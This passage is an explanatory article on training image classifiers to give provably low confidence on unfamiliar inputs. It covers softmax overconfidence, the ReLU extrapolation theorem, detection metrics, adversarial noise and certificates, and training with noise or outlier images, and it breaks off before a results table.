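# Training classifiers to give provably low confidence far from the training data

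## What does it mean for a classifier to be unsure of an unfamiliar input, and what can be proved about it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic operations. A training procedure adjusts the numerical settings of these operations until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. Along with its label, the network outputs a probability for each class. Training usually rests on the closed-set assumption that every later input comes from the same source as the training examples, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). This assumption often fails, because a classifier of animals will eventually receive a picture of something else, such as a teapot.

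Ideally the probabilities would then reveal the problem, so that a person could take over or the system could fall back to a safe state, but early experiments showed that they often do not. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, mutated images at random and kept whichever ones a network scored highest. This produced pictures that no person could recognise but that networks labelled as digits or everyday objects with 99.99% probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that even random noise got an average top probability of 91% from a classifier of handwritten digits. They also found that unfamiliar inputs tend to get a lower top probability than familiar ones, and proposed using this difference as a baseline for detecting them.

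Most work since then has tested detectors on samples of unfamiliar images. A smaller body of work, mostly from Matthias Hein's group at the University of Tübingen, tries to prove how classifiers behave on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network approaches full certainty as inputs move away from its training data in almost any direction. The group later built classifiers whose confidence is provably low far from the training data.

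### From scores to confidence

Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and horse. For a given photograph its last layer outputs three raw scores, the logits, say 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, f₃ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + exp(f₃)]

The three exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and their total is 23.8. Dividing each by the total gives 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for horse. The largest of these, 84.4%, is the classifier's confidence.

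Because of the division, the probabilities add up to one whatever the photograph shows. The classifier has no teapot class, so when shown a teapot it divides the full 100% among cat, dog and horse. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so its confidence can be high even when every logit is low. Logits of −5, −7 and −8 give the same 84.4% as the original logits. Doubling the original logits to 6, 2 and 0 doubles the differences and raises the confidence to 98.0%, and tripling them raises it to 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the overconfidence they observed to the fast-growing exponential in softmax.

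Confidence is lowest when all logits are equal. With K classes it is then 1/K, or 10% for ten classes. This uniform output is the closest thing such a classifier has to a "none of these" answer. An alternative is to add a class for junk. Nguyen and colleagues retrained digit classifiers with fooling images in a class of their own, but could still evolve new images that fooled the retrained networks, even after many rounds.

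### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's in-distribution is the kind of data it learned to label. An input that belongs to none of its classes is out-of-distribution, or OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines a whole source of data as OOD if nearly all of its inputs fall in regions where the in-distribution has practically none. For a classifier of animals, photographs of cars are OOD, but a blurry photograph of a dog is not, because its correct label is still one of the classes.

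Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count the 100 other object classes of the related dataset CIFAR-100 as near OOD, and house numbers, textures and handwritten digits as far OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) instead defines near OOD images as those that differ from the training data only in what they show, and far OOD images as those that also differ in visual style. The division is partly a convention. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues grouped datasets by how hard they were to detect rather than by meaning. They put a dataset called OpenImage-O in the far group, whereas *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) lists it as near. A result for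 "far OOD" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images were used.

Many methods also need unfamiliar inputs during training, called the training out-distribution, so that the network can learn to output low confidence on them. Hein and colleagues used smoothed noise; later papers mostly used large collections of unrelated photographs. The classifier's behavior on kinds of unfamiliar inputs that were absent from training is what matters in the end.

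### A threshold and two ways to score it

A classifier's confidence can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs by flagging any input that scores below a chosen threshold. This can also flag familiar inputs that are ambiguous, such as a photograph of a cat half hidden behind a sofa, which the classifier may score as 45% cat and 40% dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors of this type conflate being uncertain with being OOD, and that larger models and more training data do not remove the resulting errors. The objection is fair, and it means that a proof of low confidence on unfamiliar inputs is not enough for good detection, which also requires that familiar inputs keep their high confidence.

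To see how researchers score a detector, suppose a classifier gives 97% confidence to sixteen of 20 familiar test images, and 88%, 75%, 62% and 50% to the other four. It gives 90%, 70%, 60%, 45% and 40% to five unfamiliar images.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. The 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar images form 100 pairs. The sixteen familiar images at 97% each have higher confidence than all five unfamiliar ones, which accounts for 80 pairs. The familiar images at 88% and 75% each have higher confidence than four unfamiliar ones, the one at 62% than three, and the one at 50% than two. The familiar image therefore has higher confidence in 93 of the 100 pairs, so the AUC is 93%. Guessing would give 50%.

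The false positive rate at 95% true positives uses a single threshold instead. Accepting 95% of the familiar images means accepting 19 of 20, which puts the threshold at 62%. Two of the five unfamiliar images, those at 70% and 90%, also pass, so the rate is 40%. A detector with a respectable AUC can therefore still accept a large share of unfamiliar images.

Papers differ on which group they count as positive. The Tübingen papers and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) count familiar inputs as positive, while Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive. The choice doesn't affect the AUC, but it changes the false positive rate. Under Zhang and colleagues' convention, the threshold in the example must flag all five unfamiliar images. It then also flags four of the 20 familiar ones, so the false positive rate is 20%.

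The AUC also depends only on how inputs rank by confidence, not on how high the confidence is. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, the AUC was 90% even though the noise images averaged 91% confidence, because real digits usually scored even higher. A good AUC therefore doesn't mean that the probabilities can be taken at face value.

### Attack and certificate

All of this concerns unmodified unfamiliar images. Small changes to such an image, whether made by an adversary or arising by chance, can sharply raise the classifier's confidence. To study this, researchers fix a set of permitted changes, usually an l-infinity ball, which contains all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a radius epsilon. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.01, a pixel at 0.5 may move between 0.49 and 0.51, while a pixel at 0.995 may rise only to 1, since the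 result must remain a valid image. Changes this small are hardly visible.

The standard way to look for trouble inside the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), here used to push confidence up:

1. Start from the image itself or from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the confidence.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed step in its direction.
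4. Pull any pixel that has left the ball, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat, and keep the image with the highest confidence found along the way.

When the search starts from a noise image, the result is called adversarial noise. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, ran 500 steps from each of five starting points. Even a search this long shows only that the confidence can reach at least the value found. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, too many to try every combination, and PGD can stall. When a network is trained for low confidence on unfamiliar images, its confidence is often completely flat around them, so the gradient is zero and step 2 returns no direction. An attack may then fail because the search was poor, not because the classifier is robust.

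A certificate is a proved upper bound on the classifier's confidence at every point of the ball around an input, usually computed by passing ranges of values through the network in place of single values. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. A classifier trained with outlier exposure, a method that trains the network to output uniform probabilities on a large set of unrelated images, gave low confidence on the photograph, but a search within radius 0.01 found a version with high confidence. For their own classifier, they proved that no image in that ball gets more than 22.7% confidence, where 10% is the minimum. A certificate can still be too loose to be useful, since a bound of 100% is always true.

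Both approaches lead to their own version of the AUC. The quantity of interest is the worst-case AUC, in which every unfamiliar image takes the highest confidence anywhere in its ball while the familiar images stay as they are. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, call its exact computation infeasible and bracket it instead. Putting in the confidences that an attack found gives the adversarial AUC, which is too high if the attack missed something. Putting in the certified bounds gives the guaranteed AUC, which is too low if the bounds are loose. Continuing the invented example with the same 20 familiar images:

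| Unfamiliar image | Original confidence | Highest found by attack | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 58% | 65% |
| B | 45% | 73% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 98% |
| D | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| E | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| **Resulting AUC** | 93% (ordinary) | 70% (adversarial) | 35% (guaranteed) |

The true worst-case AUC lies between 35% and 70%. The certified bounds don't usefully limit the false positive rate. At the threshold of 62%, the attack gets four of the five images accepted, and the rate could be as high as 100% because all five certified bounds exceed 62%. Real detectors have the same problem. Meinke and colleagues found that no current method, including their own, gives a useful bound on the false positive rate under attack.

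The gap between the guaranteed and adversarial AUC varies widely between methods. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data and a radius of 0.01, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an ordinary AUC of 92.4% for outlier exposure and an adversarial AUC of 11.0%. For ACET, which trains the network on attacked images, the adversarial AUC was 74.5%. Both methods have a guaranteed AUC of zero, which is no useful bound, so ACET's true worst-case AUC could be anywhere from 0 to 74.5%. Meinke and colleagues' detector, which pairs the classifier with a separate certified network, had an ordinary AUC of 89.8% on the same pair of datasets. Its worst-case AUC is mediocre but known to within a percentage point, since the guaranteed AUC was 46.1% and the adversarial AUC was 46.8%.

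### Two guarantees that are easy to confuse

"Provable" refers to two kinds of result in this literature. An asymptotic guarantee describes a classifier's confidence as inputs move ever further from the training data. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) prove such a guarantee. For any tolerance δ, they compute a distance from the nearest training example beyond which no class can receive a probability above (1 + δ)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and δ = 0.1, the limit is 11%. A local certificate bounds the confidence within a set distance of one particular input, such as the chimpanzee, but not beyond that distance.

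Neither guarantee implies the other. The classifier with a certificate for the chimpanzee photograph has no asymptotic guarantee, and Meinke and colleagues note that its confidence might still rise in some direction far from the data. Conversely, an asymptotic guarantee may never take effect for real images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no two CIFAR-10-sized images are more than about 55 apart in Euclidean distance, and a chimpanzee photograph is much closer than that to photographs of dogs. Hein and colleagues give the same caveat for their overconfidence theorem, which requires an unbounded input space and so does not apply directly to images.

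A classifier can satisfy these guarantees and still be inaccurate on familiar inputs. One that ignores its input and always assigns probability 1/K to each of the K classes satisfies the asymptotic guarantee and gets the best possible local certificate around every image, but its labels are no better than chance. Its AUC is 50%, because the usual formula counts a tie as half a win; Bitterwolf and colleagues propose a stricter version that gives ties no credit. Because the guarantees don't ensure accuracy, the papers report test accuracy alongside them. The guarantees also don't cover familiar images that someone has tampered with, so a slightly altered photograph of a dog may still be classified as a cat with high confidence.

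## Why do ReLU networks grow more confident far from their training data?

Far from its training data, a ReLU network behaves like a single linear function. Its logits change at constant rates as the input moves outward, so the gaps between them keep widening, and softmax converts a wide gap into a probability near 1. Hein and colleagues proved this using little more than the network's geometry.

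### A function made of flat pieces

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a fixed offset and applies an activation function to the result. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit is therefore either on, and passes its sum to the next layer, or off, and outputs zero.

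For a given pattern of on and off units, every remaining step is a weighted sum plus an offset. Weighted sums of weighted sums are again weighted sums, so the whole network reduces to one affine map:

f(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V has one row per class. Row vₖ contains the rates at which class k's logit changes with each input value, and aₖ is that logit's offset.

Inputs that switch on different units have a different V and a. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides, because each unit restricts them to one side of a flat boundary. Polytopes are convex, so the straight line between any two points in one stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, and therefore at most 2^N polytopes. Finitely many bounded regions cannot fill an unbounded space, so some polytopes must extend to infinity.

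A function built from such pieces is piecewise affine. According to Hein and colleagues, these functions include networks with convolutional layers, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), max or average pooling, and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Networks can also use batch normalisation and remain piecewise affine, because after training it only rescales and shifts values by fixed amounts.

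For example, a classifier might take a single number x as input and have two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The logit of class A is half the first unit's output, and the logit of class B is half the second's. The two polytopes are the positive and negative half-lines, and on both of them the logits differ by half the distance from zero. If all training examples lie between −2 and 2, the difference at the edge of the data is 1 and the confidence is 73%. At distance 10 the confidence is 99.3%, and at distance 20 it is 99.995%. No training example supports this increase, which comes entirely from extending the slope that the network learned between −2 and 2.

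### The proof

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray that starts at the origin and passes through x. Since the training set is finite, αx eventually gets arbitrarily far from every training example. By the theorem, if no polytope's matrix V has two identical rows, then for almost any x the probability of one class tends to 1 as α grows.

1. **The ray ends in one polytope.** Because a polytope is convex, the ray cannot leave it and come back, so it crosses each polytope in at most one unbroken stretch. Finitely many stretches cover an infinitely long ray, so one of them never ends. Beyond some value of α, the input stays in a single polytope.

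2. **Logit differences grow linearly.** Inside that polytope, the logit of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The difference between the logits of classes k and l is therefore

   fₖ(αx) − fₗ(αx) = α⟨vₖ − vₗ, x⟩ + (aₖ − aₗ)

   The second term is constant, while the first grows in proportion to α.

3. **Confidence tends to 1.** Let k be the class with the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(fₖ) gives

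   pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−[fₖ − fₗ]))

   where the sum runs over all other classes l. Every difference in square brackets grows without limit, so every exponential tends to zero and pₖ tends to 1.

The last step fails if two classes tie for the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩, and the theorem's two qualifications rule out such ties. If two rows were identical, their classes would tie throughout the polytope, and the logit difference would stay at aₖ − aₗ however far out the input moved. If the rows differ, the classes tie only when x is perpendicular to vₖ − vₗ. Such inputs form a hyperplane, which has no volume, and there are only finitely many pairs of rows. A random direction therefore avoids all ties with probability one, which is what "almost any" means.

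Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical rows unless its output is constant. A region of constant output is easy to construct, though. Removing the second hidden unit from the example network leaves no unit active for negative x, so both rows are zero and the confidence stays at 50% however far left the input moves. But such an exception applies only to its own polytope, and Hein and colleagues left open how training could produce one in every polytope that extends to infinity.

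Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a version of this result in which only one input value grows, as when one laboratory measurement in a patient's record is far outside the usual range. Their version requires that the final polytope's matrix has no zero entries and that no two logits respond equally to the growing value.

### Why corrections to the output fail

Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfident networks. It divides all logits by a number T, the temperature, before softmax. In the two-class example, a temperature of 10 has the following effect:

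| Distance from zero | Logit difference | Confidence | Confidence with T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 62.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 50 | above 99.999% | 99.3% |
| 200 | 100 | above 99.999% | 99.995% |

The network now reaches each level of confidence ten times farther out, but it still reaches it. No fixed temperature changes the limit.

A reject option, which rejects inputs when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, also fails because confidence eventually passes any threshold below 100% far from the data. With a threshold of 99% and no temperature scaling, the example classifier would reject all of its training data and accept every input more than 9.2 from zero.

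Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques operating on a classifier's output cannot identify these far-away inputs. This conclusion is slightly too strong if the output includes the raw logits. A rule that rejected unusually large logit differences would flag the input at distance 20, because its difference is 10 and no training example has a difference above 1. But the rule would miss any unfamiliar input with an ordinary difference.

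Combining several networks does not restore a dependable signal either. Ulmer and Cinà studied ensembles of separately trained ReLU networks, as well as Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units disabled. They considered four common measures of uncertainty, including the top probability and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. If every network satisfies the no-zeros condition, all four settle at fixed values as one input value grows, so more distance eventually adds no more uncertainty. The fixed values can still indicate doubt. For example, if half the networks become certain of class A and half of class B, their average is 50% for each. But nothing ensures that the networks will disagree in this way.

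### Classifiers whose confidence fades with distance

Some classifiers behave in the opposite way. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training examples x₁, …, x_N:

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ cₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The cₖᵢ are learned weights, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from all examples, every logit approaches zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

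Hein and colleagues' second theorem gives the distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all the examples, and let C be the largest of these totals. Then all K class probabilities lie within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(C / ln(1 + Kε))

No exponential in the formula for fₖ exceeds exp(−γr²), so no two logits differ by more than C·exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this bound at most ln(1 + Kε). Each ratio of exponentials in softmax then lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε, which puts every probability between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε.

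For example, with two classes, γ = 1 and C = 10, both probabilities are between 49% and 51% at any point more than 2.5 from every training example. Narrowing that range a hundredfold, to 49.99% to 50.01%, increases the distance only to 3.3, because the examples' influence fades so fast. Hein and colleagues called proving a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

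### Two meanings of "far"

When Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until their networks became confident, most of the resulting inputs had pixel values above 1 and so were no longer valid images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that "far from the training data" refers to magnified inputs in the theorem but to unfamiliar kinds of pictures with ordinary pixel values in detection experiments.

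Pearce and colleagues report that plain softmax confidence reaches an AUC of 75% to 99% on such pictures, depending on the dataset and network. They attribute this partly to filtering. A deep network learns to respond to features that separate its training classes, and an unfamiliar picture rarely contains them in the usual combinations. The values in the last hidden layer therefore tend to be smaller, which lowers confidence much as a higher softmax temperature would.

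In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern on eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers. They measured how different each test set was from the training data by training a small model to tell the two apart. The more a test set differed, the closer the predictions came to the best constant guess, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data, or the uniform output if the classes are equally common. Adversarial inputs were an exception. Most of the shifted data consisted of altered or restyled examples of the training classes, such as rotated digits and sketches, which are not OOD in the sense used here.

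These findings don't contradict the theorem. Kang and colleagues support their findings with an analysis of ReLU networks without offsets, for inputs of length at most 1. Multiplying the input of such a network by 100 multiplies its logits by 100, so scaling an input up far enough turns even a small logit difference into near certainty. An unfamiliar picture differs from the training data mainly in its content, and the theorem doesn't predict how confident the network will be about it.

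The theorem is therefore a poor explanation for much of the overconfidence seen in practice. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained by Hein and colleagues averaged 80% confidence on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images. Pearce and colleagues tried to separate the causes of such failures and found that extrapolation mattered less than overlap, where the network gives an unfamiliar picture nearly the same last-layer features as pictures from a training class.

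### Smooth activations, normalisation and attention

Many recent networks replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU or SiLU. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that such an extension is not automatic. They trained a network of 64 GELU units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and found that its output grew without bound on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other. Units with positive input weights produced the growth on the right, and units with negative input weights produced it on the left. Of 15 networks of different sizes, 14 behaved this way. The other had only positive input weights and levelled off on the left, much like the example classifier without its second unit.

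Those networks fitted a curve rather than classifying inputs, but the proof for classifiers can be adapted to smooth activations. GELU(t) approaches t for large positive t and 0 for large negative t, and so does SiLU(t). Along a ray, the output of each unit in every layer therefore approaches a straight line or a constant, and so does each logit. If one logit has the largest slope in the limit, step 3 applies as before and confidence tends to 1, so using a smooth activation is not enough to prevent high confidence far from the training data.

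Older activation functions such as the sigmoid level off in both directions, which keeps the logits bounded. Confidence then stays below 100%, but with two classes, a logit difference that levels off at 10 still gives 99.995% confidence. The value at which the output levels off can also have little to do with the training data. Rocha and colleagues fitted a sigmoid network to the same curve, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the curve's highest value in the training range was 9.

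Layer normalisation limits growth in another way. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values leaves the result unchanged. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network trained to convergence bounds the network's expected output over all inputs, where the expectation is over random starting weights. Without normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. Experiments with small finite networks showed the same pattern. The bound depends on how training selects the weights, because other weights that fit the training data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs. The result also concerns the prediction of numerical quantities, where a bounded output is already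 useful, whereas a classifier with bounded logits can still be highly confident.

Transformers, the architecture of most language models, have attention layers that mix information from different parts of the input in proportions that vary smoothly with the input. These networks are therefore not piecewise affine, and the theorem does not cover them. Whether their output is bounded depends on where the normalisation is placed. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) shows that normalisation inside a transformer's blocks does not bound its output, because each block adds its result to a running total that can keep growing. A final normalisation just before the output layer does bound it, whatever the input and however the network was trained.

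That bound is usually too loose to help with classification. The networks that Naim and colleagues tested represent each position as a vector of 256 values, and final normalisation with standard settings limits the vector's length to √256 = 16. If the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by up to 16, which allows a two-class confidence of 99.99999%.

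## How does training on noise images lower confidence, and where does it fail?

Rescaling a ReLU network's output cannot remove its overconfidence far from the training data, so Hein and colleagues changed the training instead. They added noise images to the training data and penalised the network for confident predictions on the noise. They had also considered attaching a generative model, which estimates how likely an input is under the training data, but thought this less promising because other researchers had just found such models assigning high likelihoods to unfamiliar images.

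### Two training procedures

Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the network gives to an image's correct class. Confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) adds a term for noise images z:

loss = average of [−log p(correct class)] over training images + λ · average of [log confidence(z)] over noise images

The noise term is lowest when all K classes get the same probability, 1/K. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1, so half of every batch (the group of images behind one adjustment of the network's weights) was noise. They made the noise as follows:

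1. For half of the noise images, take a training image and shuffle its pixels. For the other half, draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Blur the result with a Gaussian filter of random width, so that neighbouring pixels have similar values, as they do in photographs.
3. Stretch the contrast back towards the full range from 0 to 1, because blurring flattens it.

The method relies on the noise almost never looking like a real training image. If it did, one term of the loss would raise the classifier's confidence on that image while the other lowered it.

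CEDA lowers confidence on the noise images it samples, but small changes to those images may still raise the confidence. Adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET) therefore searches for such changes during training. Before each weight update, it runs PGD for 40 steps from every noise image, within an l-infinity ball of radius 0.3, and applies the penalty to the version that gets the highest confidence. Each step moves a pixel by 0.0075, so 40 steps are just enough to reach the edge of the ball. The radius is 30 times the one in the chimpanzee example, but the altered noise still did not visibly resemble familiar images. Because of the search, ACET takes about as much computation as standard adversarial training, which runs the same kind of search on familiar images.

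### Results on noise

In experiments published in 2019, Hein and colleagues trained plain, CEDA and ACET networks on each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All the networks used weight decay, which keeps the weights small and reduces overconfidence by itself, so the plain networks were a fairly strong baseline.

The added noise cost little accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the test error was 8.87% for the plain network, 8.87% for CEDA and 8.44% for ACET. The largest relative increase was on MNIST, from 0.51% to 0.74% with CEDA and 0.66% with ACET. The CIFAR-10 networks had the following average confidence:

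| Test images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, without classes similar to CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

Both methods brought confidence on ordinary noise down to the minimum of 10%. Hein and colleagues generated adversarial noise within the same radius as in ACET's training, but with 200 PGD steps instead of 40. CEDA failed this test almost completely except on MNIST, where it held confidence to 10.2%, lower than ACET's 16.2%. On the other datasets, its low confidence did not extend even to images close to the noise it had trained on.

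The 11.2% for ACET is the average confidence that one search found. On CIFAR-100, Hein and colleagues saw that the attack on a given noise image either raised confidence to 100% or didn't raise it at all. ACET's average there was 1.3%, and the lowest possible is 1%, so the attack succeeded on about three images per thousand. One would expect this pattern if PGD stalls around most noise images. A longer search from more starting points, like those that later attacks on ACET used, might succeed more often.

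Neither CEDA nor ACET proves anything about a classifier's confidence, because CEDA controls confidence only at the noise images it samples, and ACET controls only the highest confidence that PGD finds in a ball. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare ACET with adversarial training on familiar images, which also performs well in tests without giving a guarantee.

### Magnified noise

The overconfidence theorem also covers networks trained with ACET. To test whether ACET at least delays the effect, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of uniform random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They repeated this 10,000 times for each network and recorded the median factor. They also moved the pixel values back into the valid range and counted how many of these images got more than 95% confidence.

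| Training data | Median factor, plain | Median factor, ACET | Above 95% in valid range, plain | Above 95% in valid range, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

With ACET, inputs had to be magnified more than five times as much before the CIFAR-10 network became nearly certain, but ACET made no difference on CIFAR-100. The MNIST network came close to the theorem's exception for constant logits. To reach 99.9% confidence among ten classes, the top logit must exceed the others by seven to nine. The MNIST network built up this gap only over a 3.0 × 10¹⁵-fold magnification, so its logits were almost constant along the way. It still became confident in the end, however, and training did not produce near-constant logits on the other three datasets.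 Training on noise therefore delays the asymptotic problem at best. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could solve it.

The results within the valid range matter more for images, and they are mostly good. On CIFAR-100, ACET eliminated the overconfident predictions within that range, even though it changed nothing outside it. On SVHN, however, half of the valid images still got more than 95% confidence. These images were made by magnifying uniform noise tenfold and then clipping it, which sets about 90% of the values to the maximum and leaves a nearly white image with scattered dark or coloured specks. ACET's training noise was blurred and had no such specks, so low confidence on that noise didn't ensure low confidence on these images.

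### Why other photographs kept their high confidence

The CIFAR-10 networks became much less confident about house numbers, which are far OOD, but not about the classes in CIFAR-100, which are near OOD. With ACET, the AUC for house numbers rose from 85.0% to 98.1%, while for CIFAR-100 it went from 85.6% to 85.2%. Noise training can also fail on far OOD images. No CIFAR-10 class resembles a classroom, and benchmarks usually count photographs of scenes as far OOD, yet ACET's average confidence on classrooms was slightly higher than the plain network's. Hein and colleagues attribute the difficulty to similar image structure. The effect seems to depend on whether a picture looks more like the training noise or the training photographs, regardless of what it shows.

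Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived a formula that helps to explain this. It concerns a close relative of CEDA's loss, the cross-entropy between the network's output and the uniform distribution. Suppose that training draws an input x either from the familiar data or from the training out-distribution, and let q(x) be the probability that it came from the familiar data. The output that minimises the expected loss is

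pₖ(x) = q(x) · pₖ(x if familiar) + (1 − q(x)) · 1/K

During training, the network sees inputs like x with their real labels in a share q of cases and with the uniform target in the rest. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the average of these targets. For example, suppose an image is equally likely to come from the familiar images or the noise images, and that among familiar images it would be a dog with 90% probability. With ten classes, the ideal output for dog is 0.5 · 90% + 0.5 · 10% = 50%.

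When the training out-distribution is noise, a photograph of a chimpanzee has a q close to 1 because it is obviously not noise, so the formula leaves its confidence unchanged. CEDA's own loss gives different values for intermediate q but agrees with the formula at both ends of q's range. Bitterwolf and colleagues similarly argue that learning to separate some classes of natural images from uniform noise provides little useful information about other classes.

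The formula describes a perfectly flexible network with unlimited data. Where neither source supplies examples, q is undefined, and a real network has to extrapolate from whatever features it used to tell the sources apart. This extrapolation can help. The network trained on house numbers became less confident about every kind of photograph that Hein and colleagues tried. ACET lowered its average confidence from 73.2% to 43.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.2% to 14.8% on classrooms. A likely reason is that it learned to detect the strokes of digits, which noise and classrooms both lack. A network trained on ten kinds of objects and animals has to respond to much more varied shapes and textures, which are also common in other photographs.

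The same contrast appears in classifiers trained on MNIST. ACET lowered their confidence on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs from 49.2% to 10.1%, but on handwritten letters only from 82.1% to 75.2%. Some of the confidence on letters is justified, since a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero.

### Photographs instead of noise

If the training outliers determine where confidence falls, photographs should work better than noise for a classifier of photographs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) presents outlier exposure, which uses real images or texts as outliers. Hein and colleagues developed CEDA at the same time. They knew of outlier exposure but preferred noise because it requires no assumption about which unfamiliar images will turn up.

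CEDA and outlier exposure use nearly equivalent losses. CEDA penalises the logarithm of the confidence, while outlier exposure uses the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, as in the formula above. Both losses are lowest for a uniform output, but their gradients differ. When a ten-class network is 99.9% confident about an outlier, the cross-entropy changes by 0.899 per unit of the top logit and the log confidence by only 0.001. As the output approaches uniform, the cross-entropy's slope falls to zero, while the log confidence's slope approaches 0.9. Bitterwolf and colleagues noted in 2020 that the difference between the losses is typically minor in practice.

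The outlier images need to be chosen carefully because they may include classes the network should recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small web pictures that was also the source of CIFAR-10. They removed the CIFAR images themselves, but other pictures of CIFAR-10 classes remained. Each of these pictures teaches the network to be unsure about something it should recognise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images, without those that belong to CIFAR classes, in their *outlier exposure* code repository.

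Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, provide a recent comparison on the OpenOOD benchmark. For the CIFAR datasets they used Tiny ImageNet-597, a set of small pictures from 597 ImageNet classes, as outliers. For ImageNet-200, which consists of 200 ImageNet classes, they used the other 800. The plain and outlier-exposed networks scored as follows:

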